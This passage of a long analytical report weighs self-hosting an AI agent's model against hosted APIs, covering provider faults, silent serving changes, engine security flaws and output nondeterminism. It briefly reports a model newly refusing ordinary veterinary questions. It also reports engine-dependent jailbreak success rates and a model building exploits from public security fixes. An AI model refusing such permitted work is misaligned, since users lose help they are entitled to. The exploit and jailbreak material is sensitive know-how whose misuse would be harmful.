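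On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. This setting controls how much the model thinks before it acts. At high effort, the model sometimes thought for so long that the screen appeared frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results but much shorter waits. The company told users about the change and let them choose a higher setting, but most stayed on the default. It reversed the change on 7 April after complaints.

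The second change was meant to save time when someone returned to an old session. Claude Code was supposed to clear the model's earlier reasoning once after an hour of inactivity, but a bug made it do so again on every later turn. The agent kept editing files and calling tools while losing its record of why it had taken its earlier steps, and users complained that it was forgetful, repeated itself and made odd tool choices. The bug got through code reviews and automated tests. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause because the bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce.

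The third was a line in the system prompt. To make the new Opus 4.7 model less wordy, Anthropic told it to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in a final response, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing showed no loss. One evaluation in a later, broader set showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line.

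The table gives the dates for all six of Anthropic's faults. "Fixed" means the day Anthropic deployed its first fix or reversed the change.

| Fault | Began | Fixed | Approximate duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September 2025 | 30 days |
| Nonsensical tokens | 25 August 2025 | 2 September 2025 | 8 days |
| Faulty search for the next token | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 September 2025 | 10 days |
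| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 34 days |
| Lost reasoning in resumed sessions | 26 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 | 15 days |
| Limit on length of responses | 16 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 | 4 days |

Some customers waited longer for a fix than the table shows. The corrected routing did not reach all of Bedrock until 18 September 2025, and Anthropic rolled back the faulty token search on another model, Opus 3, on 12 September.

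In the invented shop example, provider-side changes would do as much harm as using a weaker self-hosted model if each lasted a little over five weeks. Two of these faults lasted nearly that long, and half ended within about ten days. This somewhat favours the hosted model, but it assumes that each fault raises the rate of harmful mistakes by one percentage point. Anthropic has not published figures to check this assumption against.

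Outside evidence supports part of Anthropic's account of the 2026 problems. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes an audit in which Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that the agent had become more likely to edit before investigating, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Those symptoms fit the causes Anthropic identified, although its account doesn't confirm all her claims. InfoQ also quotes a user who pointed out that people notice poor answers in a conversation and can correct them, but in an automated pipeline the damage may stay hidden until three tasks later.

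A bad change to a system prompt can also come from a provider's own staff. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) notes three incidents in 2025 in which the social network X served users a version of the Grok model with a modified system prompt. xAI, Grok's developer, blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third.

### Changes under a fixed name

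The best argument for self-hosting depends on changes that reach customers even after they pin a version. Anthropic promises that it "does not update the weights or configuration of an existing model ID," according to documentation quoted in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026). Anthropic also says there that the serving layer, including the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic, can change and produce "minor differences."

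Huang tested Sonnet 4.6 on yes-or-no moral dilemmas in June and August 2026, using the same fixed model ID and 768 trials in matched conditions. When Huang requested low reasoning effort, the model wrote out some reasoning in 59 percent of trials in June and in none in August. With reasoning switched off, a measure of how much the order of the printed options influenced the answer shrank by about half, from -0.176 to -0.091 on a scale from -1 to 1. A measure of how much the answer depended on whether the question said "approve" or "oppose" stayed at -0.273. The model also began to refuse to answer two dilemmas about veterinary care.

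A single average score could have hidden these changes, because one tendency changed while another stayed the same. Some changes are improvements, such as being less influenced by the order of the options, but others could cause problems, such as a veterinary clinic's agent suddenly refusing to discuss the clinic's patients.

There are several reasons for caution:

- Huang reached the model through Anthropic's command-line client, which adds text of its own to each request. Apart from date and version stamps, that text was the same in both months, but the model could read the stamps.

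- The halving of the order effect comes from only 11 matched groups of questions. Two larger comparisons found reductions of between 41 and 48 percent, so the direction seems fairly secure and the exact size does not.

- Nobody outside Anthropic knows the mechanism. Huang found no announcement of the change and could not identify which part of the serving layer had moved.

- The test did not involve an agent using tools, so it does not show how many real tasks would have gone differently.

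The model went from reasoning in 59 percent of trials to none, most likely because something on Anthropic's side changed how it responds to a request for low effort. Random variation is a poor explanation. In a separate check, Huang sent identical prompts to Claude models two to four weeks apart, and the answers agreed between 97.5 and 98.8 percent of the time. A change on Anthropic's side would be compatible with the promise about weights, but this one would be more than most customers would expect from "minor differences."

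OpenAI's server configurations also change behind pinned model names, though it is less clear whether this affects the answers. OpenAI's API attaches labels to responses to identify the server configuration. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these labels by repeatedly sending the same prompt to six model names, four of them dated snapshots. The snapshots returned between 37 and 163 different labels each, and no label accounted for more than 18.8 percent of the responses from any one name.

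The new labels show that a dated model name keeps less constant than it appears to, but they aren't evidence of worse behaviour. OpenAI doesn't publish exactly what the labels mean, and Ristea and Mavroudis did not measure whether the answers changed with them.

Chauvin and colleagues monitored the output of 189 model endpoints from 10 providers for changes. Every hour for more than four months in 2025, they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and asked for one token in reply, along with the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These probabilities fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so they compared the averages of 24 consecutive requests with those of the next 24 and reported a change only when the difference was far outside the endpoint's normal range.

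They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. OpenAI's 19 endpoints had none, but they were observed for only 6.9 years in total, so the result is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4 changes per endpoint per year. It does suggest that many changes in OpenAI's server configuration have little or no effect on the model's output, although the labels that Ristea and Mavroudis counted come from a later period.

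Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models that other companies were serving. Fireworks AI's 14 endpoints changed at a rate of 2.2 times a year each. A deployer that chooses an open model for its stability, but rents an endpoint instead of running the model itself, could therefore get a less stable service than an OpenAI customer. When the researchers asked about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Fireworks AI and xAI did not reply.

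The method doesn't show what caused a change or whether the answers got worse. One of the 37 changes was probably a superficial one in how the server converted tokens into text. The method also works only where the provider returns token probabilities, as 23 percent of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter did. GPT-6 Astra doesn't return them, so its customers would have to use a more expensive alternative, such as repeated benchmark tests. Chauvin and colleagues estimated that, at GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year with their method and $332 with a benchmark of 100 algebra questions.

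### Retirement and withdrawal

Customers usually know in advance when a provider will retire a model, but they have to meet the provider's deadline. OpenAI gave six months' notice for gpt-image-1.5. Some text models have remained available for much longer. Ristea and Mavroudis could still query the snapshot gpt-4o-2024-05-13 in spring 2026, about two years after the date in its name.

Six months is enough time to run a regression suite, but the deployer may also have to rewrite prompts and tools that depended on the old model's behavior, which can introduce new faults. Anthropic spent weeks adjusting Claude Code before it released Opus 4.7, and those adjustments produced the harmful length limit. If a company can make this mistake with its own model and harness, a deployer moving to an unfamiliar model before a deadline can easily make it too.

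Providers also withdraw parts of a service while keeping the model. On 24 September 2025, between 16:00 and 17:00 UTC, requests to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter began to fail if they asked for fewer than 16 tokens of output, although OpenAI's own API still accepted them. Chauvin and colleagues noticed because their test asked for only one token. A program that used OpenRouter to get one-token yes-or-no answers from these models could have stopped working. OpenAI has also deprecated the server labels that Ristea and Mavroudis studied and left them out of its newer Responses API, so customers are losing one of the few signs that the server has changed.

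*Auditing a Moving Target* also describes providers that redirect requests from one model to another, so a retired name may keep working. The shop's agent stops when it gets an error, and someone has to investigate, but after a redirect it keeps editing customer records with a model that nobody at the shop has tested.

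## What a fixed version prevents and what it costs

Nobody outside a company that hosts its own agent can switch the agent to another model. But the company can still change the model by accident, or change another part of the setup that matters just as much. To fix a version properly, the company has to record every part of the setup that can alter the agent's behaviour and change those parts only on purpose.

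### What a self-hoster has to record

The weights are only one of those parts. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to run Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on vLLM 0.11.0. In a test of 4,000 requests, the model made 1,286 valid tool calls through Moonshot's own API but only 218 on vLLM.

Most of the trouble came from the chat template, which assembles the model's input. vLLM left out the marker that opens the model's turn, so the model often continued the conversation as plain text instead of calling a tool. vLLM also passed empty messages to the template in a form it couldn't handle, which put stray code into the prompt. vLLM's parser then threw away some usable calls because their IDs were in the wrong format. Moonshot corrected two files that aren't part of the weights: the template and a settings file for the tokenizer (the program that splits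 text into tokens). The number of valid calls then rose to about 1,000.

A complete record covers at least these things:

- The weights, with a checksum. This is a short string of characters computed from a file, and it changes if even one bit of the file changes. The deployer computes it at download and again before loading the model. A match means the file is the same one as before, not that it was a good one to start with.

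- The tokenizer and chat template, which usually come as small separate files that a checksum of the weights doesn't cover. vLLM's article identifies them by commit, a permanent ID for one saved state of a set of files.

- The engine, its start-up options, and the drivers and libraries underneath it. Saving the software as a container image, a single file holding a program and most of what it needs to run, is easier than listing every library. The graphics driver normally sits outside the container, so it needs its own entry.

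- The decoding settings. In Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, Moonshot's team traces a significant share of the odd benchmark scores that users reported to wrong decoding settings. Moonshot now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top_p of 0.95 on its own API when the model is in its thinking mode. A self-hoster has to get these right without that check.

- The system prompt, the tool descriptions and the tools themselves. If the shop's address-lookup tool starts to return postcodes in a new format, the agent may behave differently on exactly the same model.

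In *AI Model Version Pinning*, FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, asks firms to pin an explicit, immutable version of each model they use in production and to approve any new version before use. The guidance also applies to hosted models, but a hosted customer can follow it only to the extent that the provider's model names identify fixed versions.

### Which changes each remedy avoids

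Two remedies easier than self-hosting also protect against provider-side changes. The table compares all three for a deployer that writes its own harness.

| Provider-side change | Provider's snapshot | Rented open-weight endpoint | Self-hosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model version behind the same name | Avoids it until the snapshot retires | Avoids it if the host keeps to one copy, which the deployer usually can't check | Avoids it |
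| New system prompt or agent loop in the provider's product | Avoids it | Avoids it | Avoids it |
| New default setting, such as lower reasoning effort | Avoids it if the deployer sets the value in every request | Avoids it if the host obeys the value | Avoids it |
| Routing mistake or other fault on the servers | No protection | No protection | Avoids the provider's faults, but the deployer can make its own |
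| Deliberate change to the servers, such as a new filter | No protection | No protection | Avoids it |
| Withdrawal of a feature, such as token probabilities | No protection | The deployer can look for another host | Avoids it |
| Retirement of the model, or a redirect to another one | Advance notice, then a forced move | The deployer can take the same weights elsewhere | Avoids it |

A snapshot and a harness therefore solve much of the problem. They would have protected a deployer from the change in GPT-4 between March and June 2023, and from the three of Anthropic's six faults that were in Claude Code and its sister products. They would not have helped with the other three, which were on Anthropic's servers, or with the change that Huang found under a fixed Claude model name. Only self-hosting avoids those problems and the forced retirement of a model.

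S, the losses that self-hosting avoids through stability, should therefore include only losses from changes on the provider's servers and from forced moves. These may be small for some providers, including OpenAI, judging by Chauvin and colleagues' evidence.

### One open model on many hosts

The same weights can perform quite differently on different hosts. This is a drawback of renting an endpoint, which otherwise seems a sensible compromise because the deployer knows which weights it has chosen and can switch hosts if one proves unsatisfactory.

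In August 2025 the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b through a mathematics competition 32 times on each of 11 hosts. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reports that six hosts each had a median score of 93.3 percent, or 28 of 30 questions. Amazon scored 83.3 percent, Microsoft's Azure scored 80.0 percent, and CompactifAI, which sells heavily compressed models, scored 36.7 percent.

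Azure scored low because it was running an old version of vLLM that ignored the requested reasoning effort, so the model worked at medium effort when the test asked for high. Microsoft updated the engine, and by 20 August Azure had reached 93.3 percent, while Amazon was at 80.0. Durner's *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies* reports that Amazon's service also trailed the best host outside mathematics, by 6.3 points on hard science questions and by about 5 on a test of following instructions, although scores later improved.

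Tool calls matter more to an agent than competition mathematics, and results on them still varied between hosts a year later. For an August 2026 comparison, Artificial Analysis (2026) hosted the official weights itself as a reference, following each developer's instructions. On 500 tool-calling questions, gpt-oss-120b scored 37 percent on the reference server and 22 percent on some rented endpoints. Hosts parsed and formatted tool calls differently, and on some the model produced far fewer reasoning tokens at the same setting. Some hosts of another open model, GLM-5.2, cut answers off before the model had finished reasoning, and the worst scored half the reference score or less on scientific questions.

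Results were better for DeepSeek V4 Pro, where most endpoints matched the reference. So a deployer can find a good host, but has to test each one rather than assume that one host's result applies to another.

These results favour self-hosting in one respect, because the reference server was self-hosted, but benchmarking specialists set it up. The Kimi K2 engineer also had the official weights and a popular engine, but at first got fewer than a fifth of the expected tool calls. Artificial Analysis publishes the full commands for its reference servers, so ordinary self-hosters have a setup to copy and a score to aim for.

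### Deciding whether to accept an update

A self-hoster will eventually want to change something, perhaps to get a better model or to close a security hole. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a procedure for handling such updates. The procedure is meant for customers of hosted models, but self-hosters can follow it more fully because they can always refuse an update.

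The deployer starts with a "production contract", a set of measurable rules for the model's behaviour, not a legal agreement. The deployer groups tests by the type of failure they check for, runs each test several times and scores each group separately. A gate then compares each group's score with the contract and sends the update for review if any group falls short. In the paper's example, a coding assistant must pass more than 95 percent of its database tests, always produce correctly formatted data and never break a security rule.

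The grouping matters because an average can hide a serious failure. Suppose a new model raises the shop's overall success rate from 95 to 96 percent but skips the identity check in 2 of 200 address changes. Someone who looked only at the average would install the model, but a gate with a separate rule for identity checks would block it.

A test gate can't stop a change that the provider has already made on its servers. A hosted customer who detects one can rewrite its prompts, change its workflow or switch to a fallback model, but it can't keep the old behaviour. A self-hoster can keep running the old version during the review.

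Chishti and colleagues tried the procedure on seven Claude models with 25 prompts, running each prompt three to five times. Database and authentication code stayed fairly stable across models, while structured output changed more. For example, Opus 4.5 wrapped its answers in extra metadata, and Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript instead of Python. Either change could break a program that expects a particular format. The trial supports using separate groups, since an overall score would have obscured the difference.

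The study by Chishti and colleagues is weak evidence for anything more precise. They entered the prompts by hand in Claude's web interface, which doesn't show the exact version or let the user control the decoding settings. They also acknowledge choosing their pass marks by intuition. One database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one test the next. They take this as a sign of an unannounced change on the servers, but it could equally be chance, because other prompts also passed on one run and failed on another. A model that succeeds 95 percent of the time will fail at least once in five runs about 23 percent of the time.

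### Measuring drift

Before asking whether the new version is better, a deployer can check how often it does something different. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, define a drift statistic for this:

D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_t+1(x)]

Here *x* is a request drawn from the agent's normal work, *t* is the old version and *t*+1 is the new one. The function *g* gives the type of outcome, such as answering, declining, passing the request to a person or authorising an action. In practice, the deployer measures D by running both versions on its regression suite and taking the share of requests where the outcomes differ. If they differ on 40 of 1,000 requests, D is 0.04.

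D can detect changes that a success rate misses. If the update corrects 20 refund decisions and introduces errors in 20 others, the success rate stays the same but D is 0.04. Somebody at the shop can then read those 40 cases and decide whether the new pattern is acceptable. Abbas and colleagues point out that a positive D is not a failure in itself, since some changes may be improvements.

They also warn that D ignores changes within one type of outcome. If the old version tells customers they have 30 days to return a product and the new version tells them 90, both have answered, so D is zero. The deployer therefore needs to score correctness as well. It should also run the old version twice and compare the results. If those two runs differ on 30 of the 1,000 requests, most of the 40 differences between versions may be due to chance.

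### How many test runs are enough

A regression suite needs to be large to catch a modest decline. Suppose the old version succeeds on 95 percent of tasks and the new one on 92 percent. The drop sounds small, but it means 60 percent more failures. The standard formula for the number of runs needed per version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5 percent significance level and 0.84 to an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop. With these rates,

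n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0736) / 0.0009 ≈ 1,055

The deployer therefore needs about 1,055 runs of the old version and as many of the new one. Twenty-five prompts with five runs each would give 125 runs. Running each prompt 42 times would bring the total close to 1,055, but the deployer would still know very little about the agent's work outside those 25 tasks.

Comparing both versions on the same tasks, task by task, can reduce the number of tasks needed. If one version succeeds and the other fails on only 5 percent of tasks, the usual formula for paired tests gives about 430 tasks, each run once on both versions. The deployer needs fewer tasks when the two versions are more alike.

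Testing rules that allow no violations also requires large samples. An agent that breaks no security rule in 300 runs could still have a true violation rate of nearly 1 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. For a shop with 100,000 requests a year, that would be almost 1,000 violations. Software outside the model should therefore enforce the most important rules, such as the identity check, whatever the test results.

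The testing is manageable. If each run lasts two minutes and the server handles ten at once, 1,055 runs take about three and a half hours. Moonshot also offers a test suite that checks whether a server runs its Kimi models correctly. The suite takes around 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each, which a small company may not have to spare, and it doesn't cover the shop's refund policy.

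### Faults that stay frozen

Freezing a version also preserves its faults. Someone who downloaded Kimi K2 before Moonshot corrected the template, and then froze the files, would still have an agent that misses most of its tool calls. A checksum would not reveal the problem, because the files would be unchanged. vLLM's article lists the commits that contain the corrections, but a deployer that has stopped fetching new files has to find out about them on its own.

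Microsoft corrected the reasoning effort for all of Azure's customers at once, but a self-hoster running that old engine would have stayed at medium effort until someone noticed.

That repair also shows why engine updates need testing. It raised the score on the mathematics test by 13 points without changing the weights. This was an improvement for anyone who wanted high effort, but longer reasoning also tends to make an agent slower and more expensive to run. A self-hoster who installs a security patch may get a similar change with it.

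### Security holes in the engine

Going a long time without updating the engine is risky because people keep finding security holes in it. In February 2026, GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) described a flaw that lets an attacker run commands on a vLLM server by sending it a malicious video link. A default installation doesn't ask for a password. NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, lists versions from 0.8.3 up to, but not including, 0.14.1 as vulnerable.

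Another NVD record concerns a setting that is supposed to stop vLLM from running code supplied with a model. From version 0.10.1 until the fix in 0.18.0, the setting had no effect in two of vLLM's model files. In October, Ferris (2026) reported in *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0* that versions from 0.10.2 through the 0.24 series have a flaw that lets outsiders exhaust a server's memory.

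A deployer that had frozen vLLM at 0.11.0, the version in the first Kimi K2 test, would have all three flaws, though an attacker wouldn't necessarily be able to use them. The video flaw needs a model that accepts video, and the other two also involve particular models. A text-only agent on a private network might be safe from all three, but someone has to read each warning to find out.

Sometimes nothing warns self-hosters that an update is urgent. The Hacker News' *Ollama Out-of-Bounds Read Vulnerability Allows Remote Process Memory Leak* (2026) describes a flaw that lets an attacker read an Ollama server's memory, including passwords for other services, system prompts and users' conversations. It puts the number of servers at risk above 300,000. According to Indusface's *Bleeding Llama (CVE-2026-7482)*, the flaw became publicly known nearly three months after it was fixed. The release notes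 did not mark the update as urgent, and security scanners had no entry for the flaw. A self-hoster that installed only updates labelled as security fixes would have missed this one.

The warning came much faster for llama.cpp in November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers*, reports that the developers released a fix on the 24th and that a security company disclosed the flaw on the 26th. The flaw affects an optional component that spreads a model over several machines. Deployers who leave it off can update the engine at their own pace.

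### How quickly deployers patch

The available figures on patching are mostly discouraging, though none covers ordinary companies running agents. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, scanned the internet daily for a year and found 152,137 addresses with an openly reachable Ollama server. For each of five known flaws, between 0.43 and 2.90 percent of the addresses running a vulnerable version later upgraded. The mix of versions improved mainly because old servers disappeared and new ones arrived.

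Those percentages probably make self-hosters look worse than they are. About a quarter of the addresses appeared on only one day, and the median address appeared on five, so many had no time to upgrade while Xu and colleagues were watching. A server can also move to a new address. Anyone who leaves a server open to the internet is likely to be careless about updates too. Xu and colleagues also warn against applying their results to vLLM and other engines.

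Software developers who update seem reasonably quick. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025) reports that projects updated a median of 11 days after a corrected package was released. But that median excludes projects that never updated, and only a small share of the projects actively dealt with security problems. *SoK* (2026), a survey of language models in security research, cites Verizon's finding that organisations in general had fully fixed only 26 percent of the vulnerabilities known to be under attack in 2025.

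Even 11 days may be too long. The same survey describes demonstrations in which people built working attacks within hours of a public fix. In an October 2026 report in *Open-weight models*, researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, had the open model GLM 5.3 study Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. The model produced working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. vLLM, llama.cpp and Ollama are also developed in public, so attackers can study their fixes in the same way.

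*SoK* recommends installing updates by default, once automatic tests have passed. For a self-hoster, that means freezing the weights for as long as they remain useful but updating the engine often, with the regression suite always ready to run. With a suite that takes three and a half hours, the shop could install a patch the same day. If the tests find a problem, putting the server behind a firewall and a password check, as The Hacker News advises, would reduce the danger while someone investigates.

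### Falling behind the best models

An organisation that self-hosts also gives up the strongest models, since these are closed. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on Epoch AI's index of general capability, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The delay is longer for some kinds of work. In newer results, Epoch AI put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity and about seven months for a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. Some comparisons of this kind may exaggerate the delay, because a tester who rents a badly configured endpoint will underrate the open model. The shop can't work out from these figures how many extra refunds an open model would get wrong, so it would have to run its own regression suite on both models.

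Hardware can add to the delay. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less.

Freezing the model adds to the delay. If the shop installs a model that is four months behind and keeps it for a year, it will end up about 16 months behind. A hosted customer that stays on an old snapshot also falls behind, but only until the provider retires the snapshot. A self-hoster has to decide for itself when the old model is no longer good enough.

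## Whether an agent's run can be repeated exactly

Running a fixed version does not by itself give bitwise reproducibility, where the same input always gives exactly the same output, token for token. Suppose the shop has frozen everything on its server, and one evening its support agent grants a refund that the policy doesn't allow. The next morning an engineer sends the same messages to the same model at a temperature of zero, and the agent refuses, although nobody has touched the server overnight.

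An engineer who can repeat a bad run exactly will often find its cause sooner, which would raise D, the losses that self-hosting avoids through better diagnosis. Self-hosters can get closer to exact repetition than a provider's customers can, but doing so usually slows the server down, and repeating the model's output repeats only part of the agent's run.

### Why temperature zero isn't enough

Even at a temperature of zero, a model can produce different outputs from the same weights and input. Computers round after each arithmetic operation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result.

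*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the order of addition changes the result. It adds 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that many models run in. The next number after 1 in this format is about 1.0078. If the computer adds 0.0016 to 1 first, it rounds 1.0016 back to 1, and adding 0.0027 then gives 1 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043. Adding 1 gives 1.0043, which is just over halfway to the next number, so it rounds up to 1.0078. In 32-bit arithmetic, both orders give the same result.

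For every token, a model adds up long lists of numbers in an order that can depend on how busy the server is. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, explains why. When a server processes a large batch of requests, each core of its graphics processor (GPU) can compute whole sums on its own. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software may split one sum between several cores and add their partial results at the end. That changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding.

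Yuan and colleagues attributed the changing order to the timing of parallel threads on the GPU. Thinking Machines Lab disputes this. In its test, a GPU multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times and got identical results every time. It also points out that a language model's calculations normally contain no step whose result depends on which core finishes first. A server that receives the same set of requests will therefore give the same answers, but customers who share a server don't know what the others are sending. This is encouraging for self-hosters, because they can control which requests are processed together, though not the timing of threads.

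Besides batch size, the order can also depend on whether the engine is reading a prompt or generating a reply. It reads a prompt in large chunks but generates a reply one token at a time, and it may group the numbers differently in the two cases. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detent* that 100 tokens of prompt followed by 50 generated tokens can give different results from a prompt containing all 150. An agent is especially exposed to this because its harness sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step. Sometimes the engine reuses earlier calculations that are still in memory, but at other times it has discarded them to make room and has to read the conversation again from the start.

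Most of these differences are too small to change which token ranks highest, but they matter when two tokens are nearly tied. In one case Yuan and colleagues recorded, "know" had a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. In another run of the same question, "have" led by 46.65 percent to 46.64. The chosen token then becomes part of the input for every later token, so the two answers can diverge from that word on.

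*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured these shifts on four models, each running on a single GPU, while changing the other requests in the batch. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 moved noticeably, while those close to 0 or 1 hardly moved. The shifts were similar in all four models. A model's output is therefore less likely to diverge if most of its tokens have probabilities close to 1, or if its answers are short.

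### How long a run stays identical

If each token has an independent chance *p* of flipping to a different one, a run of *L* tokens stays identical with probability

(1 − p)^L

If each token has a one-in-10,000 chance of differing when a run is repeated, a run of 10,000 tokens stays identical about 37 percent of the time. The table shows how quickly this percentage falls as runs get longer. The last row applies to an agent that takes 50 steps and writes 1,000 tokens at each.

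| Tokens the model writes | p = 1 in 1,000 | p = 1 in 10,000 | p = 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37% | 90% | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | Under 0.01% | 37% | 99% |
| 50,000 | Practically zero | 0.7% | 95% |

The true value of *p* depends on the model and on what changed between the runs. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) estimates it for moves between three types of NVIDIA GPU. The paper compares the gap between the two highest token scores with how much changing the GPU shifted that gap. For about 1 percent of tokens, the gap was under 0.1, which makes the top token at most about 10 percent more likely than the second. Changing the GPU typically shifted the gap by 0.063.

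Those figures give a rough estimate of how often the chosen token changes. If 1 percent of tokens have a gap under 0.1, about 0.6 percent have one under 0.063, and half the shifts will favour the leading token and leave the choice unchanged. That leaves a flip rate of about 3 in 1,000, so even a 300-token answer would stay identical only about 40 percent of the time. When Cooper and colleagues did this calculation properly, they typically predicted about 1.5 times as much divergence as they measured.

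Different text doesn't always mean a different result. Xin and colleagues found that changing only the load on a server changed the model's answer to 33 of 1,319 school maths problems, or 2.5 percent. Cooper and colleagues compared the full text instead. When the same GPU ran differently composed batches, 6 to 25 percent of pairs diverged in ten of their twelve tests, and none did in the other two. Many of these differences presumably just replace one acceptable phrase with another. The shop's engineer needs to worry about those that make the agent approve a refund or call a different tool, because from then on the two runs also receive different information.

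### Changing the hardware

Yuan and colleagues measured how much hardware and batch size can affect test scores. They ran four models at a temperature of zero in twelve setups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 requests. On AIME 2024, a competition with 30 maths questions, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the twelve setups. The length of its answers to the same question had a standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens.

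The variation is usually smaller than the 9-point figure suggests. Each question on that test is worth 3.3 points, and the model reasons at great length before it answers. The same model's accuracy varied by only 1 point on a set of 500 maths problems. Two models that don't write out long reasoning varied by less than 2 points even on the short test. Agents tend to vary more, since they often run on reasoning models and work through many steps.

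With more precise 32-bit arithmetic, the variation on the 30 questions disappeared and the variation on the 500 problems fell to about 0.1 points. Yuan and colleagues therefore propose storing the weights in 16 bits to save memory and converting them to 32 bits for each calculation. This makes flips rare, but they are still possible because the order of addition can vary.

### Changing the engine

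Moving the same weights to another engine can have a larger effect than rounding. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, who counted the 200 engines, also compared five that people can host themselves (vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama), using Hugging Face's Transformers library as the reference. They tested five open models with between 4 and 30 billion parameters on maths, science, factual questions and programming. Within each comparison, they kept the weights, prompts, GPU and decoding settings the same. They set the temperature to zero, sent one request at a time and repeated everything with twelve random seeds.

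Across the 20 combinations of model and test, the largest gap between the best and worst engine was 16.6 percentage points. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved 78.5 percent of the school maths problems with the reference library and 61.9 percent with Ollama. The two setups gave different answers to 27 percent of the problems, including some that both got wrong. But half of the 20 gaps were under about 3.3 points.

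Most of the 16.6 points came from Ollama's defaults rather than from arithmetic. Ollama added an extra token at the start of the prompt, even though Pape and colleagues had set it to leave the prompt unchanged. Removing the token raised the model's score by 7.4 points. Ollama also penalised repeated words, which is a poor setting for a calculation that needs the same numbers several times. In a separate test, turning the penalty off raised the score by 11.7 points. A self-hoster can correct both settings but has to notice them first.

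Smaller differences remained after Pape and colleagues matched the settings. Turning off Ollama's reuse of earlier calculations changed the DeepSeek model's science score by 3.5 points, or 7 questions out of 198. Timing generally doesn't affect the output, but it did in LMDeploy when two tokens had exactly the same score, because the choice between them depended on which part of the GPU finished first. No single optimisation consistently made models better or worse, so no engine was obviously the right one to recommend.

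The engine also affected how easily attackers could manipulate a model. On JailbreakBench, a set of prompts designed to get harmful answers, the success rate of attacks on the DeepSeek model varied by 8.9 percentage points between engines. The rate was 51.8 percent with vLLM, so the model was easy to attack on every engine. Llama 3.1 8B consistently resisted attacks, which succeeded only 2 percent of the time with vLLM. These were single prompts, not attacks on an agent with tools. Still, a safety score from one engine may not hold on another.

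Deployers often can't check this from published research. Pape and colleagues searched more than 35,000 conference papers from 2023 to 2025 and used a language model to help identify 9,018 that reported running open-weight models locally. Of the 2,257 that didn't link to any code, only 36 percent named the engine. Of those that linked to a GitHub repository, 63 percent included a file listing the required software, though such files don't always state the versions.

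Results differed between engines, but with one request at a time, llama.cpp, Ollama and SGLang each produced identical scores across the twelve seeds on nearly everything except the factual questions. This supports Thinking Machines Lab's explanation, though identical scores don't prove that the text was identical. vLLM's scores varied more, and one of its science scores had a standard deviation of 2.6 points. Avoiding batching therefore removes a major cause of variation for a self-hoster, but some variation may remain.

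### The price of exact repetition

Thinking Machines Lab proposed a more general solution, batch-invariant kernels. A kernel is a small program that performs one operation on a GPU, and a batch-invariant one adds up each request's numbers in the same order however many other requests are in the batch. A summary on OpenAI's developer forum, also called *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, reports that standard vLLM produced 80 different completions of the same prompt at a temperature of zero, while the batch-invariant version produced only one. A personal blog, *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable*, says that the differing completions agreed for their first 102 tokens.

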